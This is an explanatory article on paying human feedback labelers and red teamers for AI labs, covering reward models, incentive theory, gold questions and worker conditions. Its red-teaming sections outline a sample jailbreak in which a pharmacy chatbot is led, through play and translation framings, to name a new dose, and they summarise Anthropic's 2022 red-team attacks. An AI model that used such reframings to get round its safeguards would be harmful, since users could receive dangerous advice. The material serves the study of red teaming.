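# How to pay human feedback labelers and red teamers

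## What labs buy from labelers and red teamers, and why the pay is hard to set

AI labs, which build large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pay labelers to rate, compare or correct model outputs. The labs then train later versions on these judgments. They also pay red teamers to try to make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. Pay for both kinds of work is hard to set because a lab can seldom tell from a click or a written report how hard the person tried, and it often has no right answer to compare the work with. A lab therefore has to decide what the pay should depend on as well as how much to offer.

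### Preference labels and reward models

In the basic labeling task, a labeler compares two answers that a model has written to the same prompt, such as a request to explain a lease to a first-time tenant. The labeler reports which answer is better, and that report is a preference label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write each data point as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and Z is 1 if the labeler prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise.

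The lab then trains a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these labels. The reward model gives any answer a numerical score r, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the labelers' choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply that people would pick the first answer about 73% of the time. After training, the reward model can score any number of new answers without more human ratings. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge, describes how ChatGPT's reward model rewarded the chatbot whenever it did something that people would probably like. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A common alternative skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labeled pairs.

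Careless labels make a preference look weaker than it is. Liu and colleagues model a labeler who judges some comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose 80% of people would, on reflection, prefer the first answer. If every labeler reads carefully, about 80% of the labels favor it. If half of the labels are coin flips, the share falls to 65%, and the gap between the two answers' scores that best fits the labels shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.62. A lab can't tell from a single label whether it was a coin flip. A vote for the less popular answer may be careful, because people can legitimately prefer different things and most comparisons have no "true label". Liu and colleagues cite several earlier studies that put the noise in preference datasets above 20%.

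Labelers' daily work involves reading and writing as well as rating. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of candidate responses. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. A worker on the platform Outlier told Nieman Lab about similar work, done mostly in 30-minute blocks, in which the worker reads an anonymized chat and rates the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

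Labs now also pay professionals to write the rubrics. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers and found lawyers, screenwriters and chemists who write criteria for a good answer, write the ideal answer, or grade other people's criteria. On November 30, in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026) quoted a recruiting email that offers generalists much the same mix of work. Rubrics make a judgment more explicit, but someone still has to decide whether the rubric is good, and Dzieza notes that no objective test exists for good financial analysis or advertising copy.

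### One red-team session

Red teaming began in military simulations, and computer-security firms later adopted the term for hired attackers who try to break into a client's network. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (2024), by the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter, gives the clearest account of how AI red teaming could run as a paid process.

For example, a pharmacy's website might have a chatbot that must never tell customers to change a prescribed dose. A red teamer asks it to recommend a different dose, and it declines. The red teamer recasts the request as a scene in a play, then as a translation exercise, then spreads it over a long conversation. On the twelfth attempt, the chatbot names a new dose. The red teamer submits the input and output to a validator, the person or program that decides whether a submission counts. The validator checks whether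 the input falls within the agreed use of the product, whether the output is unwanted, and how severe it is. A submission that passes becomes an accepted finding. Rehse and colleagues propose a reward that rises with the harm the output could do and with the novelty of the attack.

The check on context matters because the same output can be a finding in one product and normal behavior in another. Invented facts, for example, are fine when a user wants a short story but unacceptable when the user wants political news. When Rehse and colleagues wrote, red teaming had no standard procedure, and each developer chose its own incentives and way of reporting results.

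### From lab to vendor to worker

Labs buy much of their labeling through data vendors, companies that recruit the workers, run the software and deliver the finished data. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the largest. Google has used several outside firms for rating work, including Accenture and, earlier, Appen, according to a Guardian investigation quoted in Casilli’s *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

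Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the large general models that chatbots run on. Those figures come from The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers. A Chinese summary of the reporting, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), adds that about two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, and that Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

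SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor's website describes the company's income as a flat percentage fee. But Mercor's margin moved six points in about a year, which suggests that the fee varies by project, though a change in the mix of work could also explain it. The company expects its margin to reach 56% by 2030. If contractor pay still counts as a direct cost then, workers would receive at most 44 cents of each dollar customers spend.

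The lab sets the total price by choosing among competing vendors, and the vendor sets the worker's rate. About half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, in contracts worth eight figures, so the vendors have reason to bid low. Dzieza writes that when a lab changes its instructions halfway through a project, tasks take longer, the work costs more than the vendor estimated, and the vendor either cuts the rate or presses people to work faster. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and invited the thousands of people working on it to do the same job for $16.

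Workers can accept the rate or leave. They have little to bargain with, because managers refer to the customer only as "the client" and confidentiality agreements stop workers from proving their experience to the next employer. There is also no single market rate. In early December 2026, the best-paying platform typically advertised over four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

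### The principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when the party that pays (the principal) cannot observe the effort of the party that does the work (the agent). Liu and colleagues treat the lab as the principal and the labeler as the agent. They do not assume bad intentions, because tiredness and lack of expertise also produce poor labels. When the lab hires through a vendor, the problem occurs twice, because the lab cannot fully see how the vendor manages its workers and the vendor cannot fully see how carefully the workers read.

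In a simple example, a labeler can click through a batch of 100 comparisons at random with almost no effort, but would need $20 to make up for the extra time and fatigue of reading them carefully. A careful batch is worth $40 to the lab and a random one is worth nothing. At a price of $30 for careful work, both sides would come out $10 ahead. But the lab sees only the labels, and can't tell from them whether the labeler read carefully. Once the lab promises $30, the labeler comes out about $30 ahead by clicking at random and only $10 ahead by reading. A lab that expects random clicks won't offer the $30, so the two sides never make a trade that would have helped them both.

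The lab can learn very little about one labeler from whether the trained model improves, because that result comes late and depends on the work of many people.

Suppose instead that the lab pays only for batches that pass a rough check, which careful batches pass 90% of the time and random batches 50% of the time. Care raises the chance of payment by 40 percentage points, so the payment must be at least $50 to cover the $20 of effort (0.4 × $50 = $20). The lab's expected cost for a careful batch is then $45 (0.9 × $50), which is more than the batch is worth.

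The lab cannot solve this with fines, because a labeler who has just worked through 100 comparisons will not accept a bill for them. Payments therefore can never be negative, a restriction economists call limited liability. If the lab could pay $25 for a pass and charge $25 for a failure, the difference would still be $50, so labelers would still earn more by taking care, and the expected cost would drop to $20. Without fines, the lab can lower its costs through better measurement. With a sharper check that a random batch passes only 10% of the time, a payment of $25 is enough, and the expected cost is $22.50.

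A lab also has a fixed budget, and $45,000 buys 1,000 careful batches with the rough check but 2,000 with the sharp one. Finally, workers can leave. Under the sharp check, a careful labeler earns on average only $2.50 more than the effort costs. If another platform offers a larger gain, the labeler will switch unless the lab raises its offer, however well the lab measures the work.

### Effort, honesty, collusion and gaming

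Labs need labelers to report their judgments truthfully as well as put in effort. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) models effort and truthfulness as separate choices. A careful labeler can still give a false label, for example by studying two answers closely, preferring the blunt one, and reporting the polite one because the client seems to want it. A bonus large enough to make people read the answers will not by itself make them report what they think.

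If pay depends on whether labelers' labels match, a group can collude by agreeing in a chat channel to always choose the longer answer. Their labels then match but carry no information about quality. Red teamers can also collude, for instance when one gives a working attack to a friend and both submit it.

Workers can game the score on their own, raising whatever number determines their pay without doing the work it stands for. Mercor tracks working time to the second and sets a target time for each task. Dzieza spoke to a worker who switched the tracker off while reading the instructions, stopped it on reaching the target, and finished the task unpaid. The worker was trying hard and lost money by doing this, and the vendor got a false record of how long the task takes, a figure it needs for its next estimate.

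### How the two jobs differ

Labels are numerous and similar, and each is worth little alone. Having several people label the same pair of responses is useful. If ten labelers split eight to two, the lab learns roughly how people in general would divide. Because each labeler produces many labels, the lab can also inspect a sample to estimate the quality of the rest. But a label is often a matter of taste, so even a thorough inspection may not settle whether a particular label was right.

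Red teaming reverses most of this. If ten red teamers submit the same trick, the lab has one weakness to fix, and the last nine reports add almost nothing. Findings also vary enormously in value, and the most valuable can be very hard to find. Jailbreaks are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity one. People can also find fewer weaknesses while working as hard as before. One linguist told Dzieza about a job that required questions the model could not answer. As models improved over 2025, the linguist went from three or four accepted pieces a week to one at best. That job concerned ordinary mistakes rather than dangerous behavior, but a red teamer paid per success would have lost income just as steeply in the same position.

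A finding is easier to check than a label because the lab can run the input again and see what happens. But when a red teamer submits nothing, the lab has nothing to run and can't tell from the empty report whether they spent a week on clever attacks or an afternoon on lazy ones. Rehse and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to rule out unwanted behavior completely, and that red teaming should measure how hard that behavior is to produce. On that view, a week of skilled attacks that all fail is a result worth paying for, provided the lab can tell that the work was done.

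Labs and researchers have five main ways to pay for such work:

- Hourly pay buys a person's time, and the payer relies on choosing good people and supervising them.
- Known-answer checks mix in gold questions, tasks whose right answer the payer already knows, and tie a bonus to how well the worker does on them.
- Peer prediction pays for a label according to its statistical relation to other people's labels, with no known answer needed.
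- A contest pays by rank, so that a participant's reward depends on doing better than the others.
- A bounty is a posted reward for each valid new finding, and usually only the first person to report it collects.

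## The case for paying by the hour and choosing people well

The argument for paying by the hour is that a lab can measure only part of what it wants from the work, and a bonus for that part can lead labelers to neglect the rest. But under an hourly wage, a labeler who clicks at random earns as much as one who reads every answer, so the lab relies on picking conscientious people, giving them clear instructions, and keeping the good ones.

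### How a speed bonus reduces care

Economists long had trouble explaining why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proposed an answer based on jobs with more than one part. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. This gives the teacher a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, because the tests cover only basic skills.

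A labeler's job divides in a similar way. The vendor's software can count how many comparisons the labeler finishes, but not how closely they read. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the labeler has a single pool of attention to split between speed and care, and earns

pay = β + α × (measured speed)

where β is the fixed wage and α is the bonus rate. The model assumes that tiredness depends only on the total attention spent, so reading is no more tiring than clicking. It also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, because up to a point they don't mind working.

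If the bonus α is zero, the labeler gains nothing by favoring speed over care and is willing to split their attention however the lab asks, so the lab can get careful reading by asking for it. If α is above zero, the labeler puts all their attention into speed, because speed and care are equally tiring but only speed earns the bonus. When unread comparisons are worthless to the lab, it therefore does best by paying no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even for workers who don't mind an uncertain income.

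Suppose a labeler earns $24 an hour and needs three minutes to read a pair of answers carefully, or one minute to skim it. The labeler can do 20 comparisons an hour by reading or 60 by skimming. If the vendor adds 10 cents per comparison, the labeler makes $26 an hour by reading and $30 by skimming. With a bonus of one cent, the labeler makes $24.20 or $24.60, and in the model even that difference is enough to make the labeler skim. Most people take some pride in their work and would not start skimming for 40 cents an hour. A person starts skimming once the bonus outweighs their wish to do the job properly, and the lab can't see when that happens.

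Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover the milder case in which people keep up some care despite the bonus. If the vendor can measure speed without error, the best bonus rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the lab's gain from a little more speed and B₂ its gain from a little more care. C₁₂ measures how much harder extra care becomes as the labeler works faster, and C₂₂ measures how much harder it becomes as the labeler takes more care. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care the labeler gives up for each extra unit of speed. If one more comparison is worth 50 cents to the lab, but hurrying to finish it removes 60 cents' worth of care from the batch, the formula gives minus 10 cents, and the lab should not reward speed at all. If working faster instead made careful reading easier, C₁₂ would be negative and a speed bonus would improve both speed and care.

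A lab can also put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this split helps. One worker Dzieza interviewed marks when people start and stop speaking in audio clips, to the millisecond. A lab could check that work and pay for output, while paying an hourly wage to the people who judge essays.

### Choosing people before the work starts

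A bonus can't give someone a chemist's knowledge, so a lab that needs expertise has to select for it under any payment scheme. Selection can also find people who are careful by habit. Suppose 40% of applicants are careful, and each applicant does a paid trial batch that the lab's staff read closely. If 90% of the careful applicants pass and 30% of the others do, then out of 100 applicants, 36 careful and 18 careless people pass, which raises the careful share to 67%. A second, independent trial raises it to 86%. But people may work harder during a trial than afterward.

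OpenAI used this approach for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how labs have chosen values and data for their models, reports that the screening test mainly measured how well applicants agreed with the developers when flagging sensitive content and ranking answers. Those who passed went through onboarding, worked from detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

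OpenAI also changed its priorities partway through, asking labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A lab that pays by the hour can make such a change by sending out new instructions, while one that ties pay to a score also has to redesign the score.

There is less evidence that the screening itself worked. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test. Members of the screened group agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% in the unscreened group. Agreement is a poor measure of quality, since two people can agree because both overlooked something offensive, and OpenAI designed the test partly to find people who notice such things. Still, these figures are no evidence that screening made the labels more consistent. OpenAI's later screening is harder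 to judge because *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about how the company chose labelers for GPT-4 and subsequent work.

Some screening is much cruder. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) gave online workers 15 real questions and three screening questions. One screening question asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry", and another asked how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. Questions like these remove people who are not trying at all, but do little to separate good workers from mediocre ones.

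Commercial vendors screen more heavily. Surge AI tests workers in their field, checks their backgrounds and continues to evaluate them, according to *Surge AI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Mercor starts with a video interview conducted by an AI and asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens and show their work, according to *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reposted by The Lowdown Blog.

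### What Anthropic paid its red teamers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public account of red teamers' pay. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork. The Upwork group earned $20 an hour. The Mechanical Turk group earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 to $19 an hour.

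Participants were instructed to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. They wrote a short description of their plan, kept to one topic per attack, and avoided obvious profanity. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and this rating did not affect their pay.

Payment per set rewarded speed, and some people responded as we would expect from the multitasking argument. They used a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group, then changed the letter and the group to produce many attacks with little thought. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive on Mechanical Turk to finish as many tasks as possible. The project had only 17 people on Upwork, too few compared with Mechanical Turk to test whether hourly pay prevents this.

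A bonus for successful attacks would have made pay depend partly on who happened to review the transcript. Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts, and they often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and the original red teamer was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

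Anthropic paid the reviewers by the hour, at $20 or more. Professionals who had managed people exposed to harmful content had advised against task quotas, because quotas add stress to work that is already upsetting. This argument for hourly pay applies even where a lab can measure output well.

The results also support choosing red teamers carefully. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, and some people were much better than others at getting harmful replies. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff got the model to play a malevolent character by asking it to, a type of attack that was missing from the dataset. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell if the answers were right. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in organizations that specialize in such fields.

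### Hourly rates and conditions in 2025 and 2026

Recruiters have since offered some experts very high hourly rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October 2026. But rates differ most between platforms in law, medicine and finance, where AITraining.jobs found that the median advertised rate in early December was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. A journalist working nearly full-time for Outlier, Scale AI's gig platform, told Nieman Lab that the work paid about $35 an hour.

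An advertised hourly rate overstates earnings if some hours are unpaid. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for such time. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective wage to about $13.60, and eight would reduce it to about $11.75. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so these figures may not be typical.

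Preparation is often unpaid too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found UK advertisements in which Outlier offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 and warned of lower rates during onboarding. Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* reports that a worker filed a proposed class action against Surge AI in California in May 2025, accusing the company of not paying for the extensive training and testing it requires before a project. Unpaid tests reduce the vendor's selection costs, but they may also drive away the experts it most wants, who have other ways to earn money.

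Time limits can turn an hourly wage back into a reward for speed. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. At Mercor, a retail expert writing questions that a model could not answer saw the target time fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Dzieza reports that the expert began asking chatbots for help with the questions. Another Mercor worker saw people admit in the group chat to overrunning a target, and found them gone the next day. If workers have to be fast to keep their jobs, speed still determines what they earn over a month, even at a fixed hourly rate.

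Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also helps explain why vendors watch hourly workers so closely. It predicts more performance pay for people who work at home, where an employer has little control over what else they do. An employer who wants to pay a flat wage can restrict those other activities instead. Mercor uses its time tracker partly to stop contractors from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had caught some doing so.

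In California, vendors that call their workers independent contractors weaken their legal position when they supervise them closely. Clarkson Law Firm, which is suing Surge AI, explains in *AI Taskers and Trainers* that state law presumes a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the worker is free from its control.

### Future work as a reason for effort

The main objection to flat pay is that, once hired, a worker has no financial reason to try. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) lists four aims for a payment scheme: it should never fine workers, cost no more than necessary, encourage honest reports and encourage effort. A flat fee that compensates workers for careful work meets the first three but doesn't encourage effort. Even its support for honesty is weak, because workers earn the same whether or not they tell the truth. The paper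 cites a study in which 46% of Mechanical Turk workers failed at least one attention check, twice the rate among students.

Supporters of flat pay reply that workers want to be hired again. Suppose a labeler's job is worth $25 a week more to them than their next-best option, after allowing for the effort of reading carefully. Skimming this week would save them $20 worth of effort but raise their chance of losing the job by 10 percentage points. If they expect 20 more weeks of work, skimming would cost them $50 on average (0.1 × 20 × $25), which is more than the $20 it saves, so they read carefully.

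A supervisor can make this decision by looking over a month of work, without promising in advance to reward any particular number, so workers have no published formula to aim at. But the job has to be worth keeping. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project on training safer models, the data supplier paid an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average. Workers had eight-hour weekdays and free weekends. Experiments have tested whether a higher wage also improves the work directly.

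The threat weakens when projects are short. If the labeler in the example expects only four more weeks, skimming costs $10 on average and saves $20. Labs often buy one batch of data, pause to see how it affects the model, and then ask for something different. One Mercor worker told Dzieza that her first project stopped two days after she joined and ended for good a few days later, so careful reading could not have saved her job. On Surge AI's platform, workers may log in and find no tasks, with no explanation. People who can't tell whether they lost work because of carelessness, low demand or an error have little reason to think that care will protect them next time.

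The threat of being dropped also fails when people can easily come back. If a dropped labeler can open a new account and lose only one week of work, skimming costs them $2.50 on average. Background checks and video interviews help even if they reveal little about skill, because they make it harder to return under another name. They don't stop a careless worker from moving to a different vendor, and confidentiality agreements make it hard for that vendor to learn about the worker's bad record.

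## The case for bonuses tied to questions with known answers

A bonus for correctly answering questions with known answers gives labelers a reason to read carefully even if they expect no more work next month. Because they can't tell these questions from the others, they have to take care over all of them. The bonus is cheap when questions have clear answers and labelers do their own work. It is much less effective for close calls, and it becomes very expensive once labelers can copy from an accurate AI.

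### Setting the size of the bonus

Suppose a batch of 100 comparisons contains ten gold questions, and the lab pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least eight of them right. For a labeler who is right on a share a of gold questions, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = 45 × a⁸ × (1 − a)² + 10 × a⁹ × (1 − a) + a¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. A careful labeler who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.930, and a careless one who is right 60% of the time passes with probability 0.167. Care therefore raises the chance of the bonus by 0.763. If care again costs the labeler $20 of effort, the bonus must be at least $26 ($20 / 0.763), and the lab pays about $24 on average for a careful batch. With one gold question instead of ten, care would raise the chance only from 0.6 to 0.9, so the bonus would have to be at least $67 and the lab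 would pay about $60 on average for a careful batch.

Spot checks serve the same purpose without a stock of known answers. A trusted person answers a few of the questions a labeler has already answered, and the lab compares the two sets of answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied how to get the most from a limited number of these checks. They favor a simple rule that pays a labeler for agreeing with the trusted person on checked questions and a fixed amount on the rest. The labeler's pay then doesn't depend on what other labelers report, so careful and honest answers are the best choice whatever the others do.

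Gao and colleagues prove that a lab would need more checks if it replaced the fixed amount with a peer-prediction payment, which uses other labelers' reports as extra evidence. The proof covers every suitable peer-prediction rule they knew of, and assumes the lab wants honesty to pay everyone at least as well as any other pattern of reporting. They had also used the simpler fixed-amount rule for three years in a large class whose students graded one another, and report that it worked well. In simulations for *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), peer prediction was equivalent to only a few spot checks when everyone made little effort, because it compared each person with peers whose reports were noisy, but that number rose quickly as effort increased. Trusted checks therefore seem to matter most when a lab starts with careless workers.

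A pass mark also rewards lucky guesses. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a pay scheme that lets workers skip questions they are unsure about. In the version the paper is named after, each right answer to a gold question doubles the pay, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With three gold questions and a starting amount of $1, a worker earns $8 for three right answers, $4 for two right answers and a skip, and nothing after any mistake. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer gains on average by giving it, because 0.7 × 2 is more than 1, while someone who is 40% sure does better to skip.

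Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule both makes this honest behavior strictly best and pays the minimum to a worker who gets every attempted gold question wrong. In tests on Mechanical Turk with over 900 pairs of workers and tasks, their rules often cut errors by half or more at the same or lower cost. These tests used questions with one correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge. A labeler choosing between two decent essays may be unsure because the essays are close in quality, and a lab that wants to know how people's preferences split would not want such labelers to skip the question.

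### Why extra checks help less than expected

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding gold questions improves a lab's measure of care more slowly than one might expect. In the paper's model, a labeler chooses a level of care θ, such as the share of pairs to read properly. The lab uses the labeler's answers to n gold questions to compute the maximum likelihood estimate of θ, which is the level of care that would make those answers most probable. It pays every labeler a base wage and adds a bonus if the estimate clears a pass mark.

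As n grows, a labeler whose accuracy stays safely above the pass mark becomes exponentially less likely to fail through bad luck, but labelers respond by adjusting how much care they take. Suppose the lab uses 100 gold questions with a pass mark of 80. A bonus of about $20 is now enough to deter outright carelessness. A labeler who is right 90% of the time passes 99.9% of the time, and one who eases off to 86% still passes 96.4% of the time. Easing off therefore loses the labeler about 70 cents of bonus on average. If the $20 of effort is spread evenly between 60% and 90% accuracy, easing off saves about $2.70 of effort, so the labeler does it.

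To keep care at 90%, the lab has to move the pass mark closer to 90, and then some careful labelers fail through bad luck. The proof is based on how much a little more care raises the chance of the bonus. This gain, plotted against the level of care, forms a bell curve centered on the pass mark, and more questions make the curve taller and narrower. Labelers stop adding care when the gain is no longer worth the effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that, with n gold questions, labelers stop at a level of care above the pass mark by an amount of order √(log n / n), and that the chance of an undeserved failure falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 to 400 gold questions cuts that chance by a factor of about 2.3. Undeserved failures cost the lab money because most people dislike uncertain pay and want a higher average to accept it.

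A lab can reduce this problem by paying for each right answer, since labelers then gain from extra care whatever their score. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compare such linear bonuses with pass-or-fail ones by measuring how much worse off the lab is than if it could observe labelers' care directly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, this loss shrinks like 1/√(n log n) as the number of checks, n, grows. With a linear bonus, it shrinks like 1/n, so four times as many checks reduce it to a quarter. They prove that no payment rule can make the loss shrink faster.

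This ranking can reverse when payments can't be negative and the lab has no base wage to cut. In the example with ten gold questions, care adds three right answers on average, so a linear bonus must pay $6.67 per right answer to make up for $20 of effort. A careful labeler then earns $60, compared with $24 under the pass mark, because the lab also pays for the six answers that a careless labeler would have got right. But if labelers wouldn't accept the batch for less than $80, the lab can pay a $20 base wage plus the linear bonus at no extra cost. Linear bonuses therefore suit jobs with a substantial wage better than small online tasks where the bonus is most of the pay.

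### Choosing good gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues draw two criteria for gold questions from their model. A gold question should have a highly certain answer, because on a pair that splits people evenly, the lab can't tell a thoughtful answer from a random one. It should also have the same format as the ordinary questions, because labelers who recognize it will answer it carefully and skim the rest. The researchers suggest using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, since labelers can learn to recognize a small set.

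A lab can find candidate questions by taking a reward model it already has and picking the pairs on which the model is most confident. In tests, among the most confident tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets. Experts can then remove any bad questions that remain.

The researchers tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for studies. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were checks, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base payment. For 45 people, the checks were gold questions that looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common type of attention check in surveys.

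Among people given real gold questions, those who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Real gold questions separated good labelers from poor ones by 11 percentage points instead of 7, which is useful to a lab deciding whom to keep or how to rank people. The sample was small, though, and because everyone could earn a bonus, the experiment couldn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It also didn't test close calls, because the seven ordinary pairs had fairly clear answers.

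### When labelers can copy an AI

Gold questions give labelers much less reason to be careful when they can get nearly all of them right without reading. Suppose the careless labeler in the ten-question example copies from an AI that is right 88% of the time. The copied answers pass with probability 0.891, while careful ones still pass with probability 0.930. Care now raises the chance of the bonus by only 0.038, so the bonus must rise from $26 to about $520. A labeler who copies everything would then collect about $463 on average. Requiring all ten answers to be right lowers the bonus to about $285 and the average cost of a careful batch from $483 to $99, but careful labelers would then fail about two times in three.

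Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this problem gets worse without limit as the AI improves. In their model, the AI suggests an answer that is wrong with probability p. A labeler who makes effort e catches a wrong suggestion with probability q(e), and otherwise submits it. The final answer is therefore right with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

If the lab pays R for each right answer, a little more effort earns the labeler R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the rate at which effort raises the chance of catching a mistake. The labeler will make the effort only if this covers its cost, c′(e), so the lab needs

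R ≥ c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

Each time the AI's error rate halves, the reward has to double, so a drop from 12% to 0.1% requires a reward 120 times as large.

Yin and colleagues then extend the result to any rule under which pay depends only on which answers are right and never falls when more of them are right. Such rules include pass marks, gold questions and random spot checks. For labelers who don't mind risk, the average payment must grow at least as fast as log(1/p). This minimum rises much more slowly, only about tripling as errors fall from 12% to 0.1%, but it still has no upper limit.

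The result assumes that labelers care only about money and effort, know both the payment rule and the AI's error rate, and never change a correct suggestion to a wrong one. Pride in the work would weaken the result. The proof also requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, whereas a real lab can change its rule when its AI improves. But even with a new rule, a short test needs a very large bonus when the AI rarely errs. If the AI errs once in 1,000 questions, a labeler who copies its answers gets a perfect score on a ten-question test 99% of the time. Perfect care raises that chance by only one percentage point, so the bonus must be about $2,000 to justify $20 worth of effort. The lab would need 1,000 gold questions for the AI to make one mistake on average.

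Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School had earlier described the problem for companies that pay people to oversee AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, their research suggests that a company may rationally accept occasional AI failures, or even choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Oversight costs less when an AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people know where to look.

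The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant AI mistakes on purpose. In a random share ρ of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks, the software shows the labeler a wrong suggestion, and the lab pays a bonus b for correcting it. A labeler who doesn't mind risk then chooses effort so that

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The AI's natural error rate p no longer appears in the formula. Suppose q(e) = e and effort costs e²/2 dollars per task. If the lab plants mistakes in 10% of tasks and pays $8 for each one corrected, labelers choose an effort of 0.8, so they also catch 80% of the AI's real mistakes. The bonus costs 64 cents per task on average, however good the AI is. In the ten-question example, a labeler who copies would get every planted question wrong, while a careful labeler who judges independently would still be right 90% of the time. A bonus of about $21.50 would therefore be enough.

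The planted mistakes have to look natural, because labelers who could recognize them at a glance would correct them, collect the bonus and copy the rest of the AI's suggestions. A lab can alter correct suggestions, which is easy to do in large numbers, or reuse mistakes the AI made in the past, which are more realistic but limited in supply. In experiments with survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues reached the same statistical precision with budgets about 80% and 70% smaller than those of other methods. But they used simulated labelers whose effort follows a formula, so the savings depend on real people responding similarly to the bonus and failing to spot the planted mistakes.

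The lab also has to control the AI, but it can't alter what an outside chatbot answers when a labeler pastes in a question. It can pick gold questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, but this makes the batch less typical of the work the lab wants done, and such questions become harder to find as models improve.

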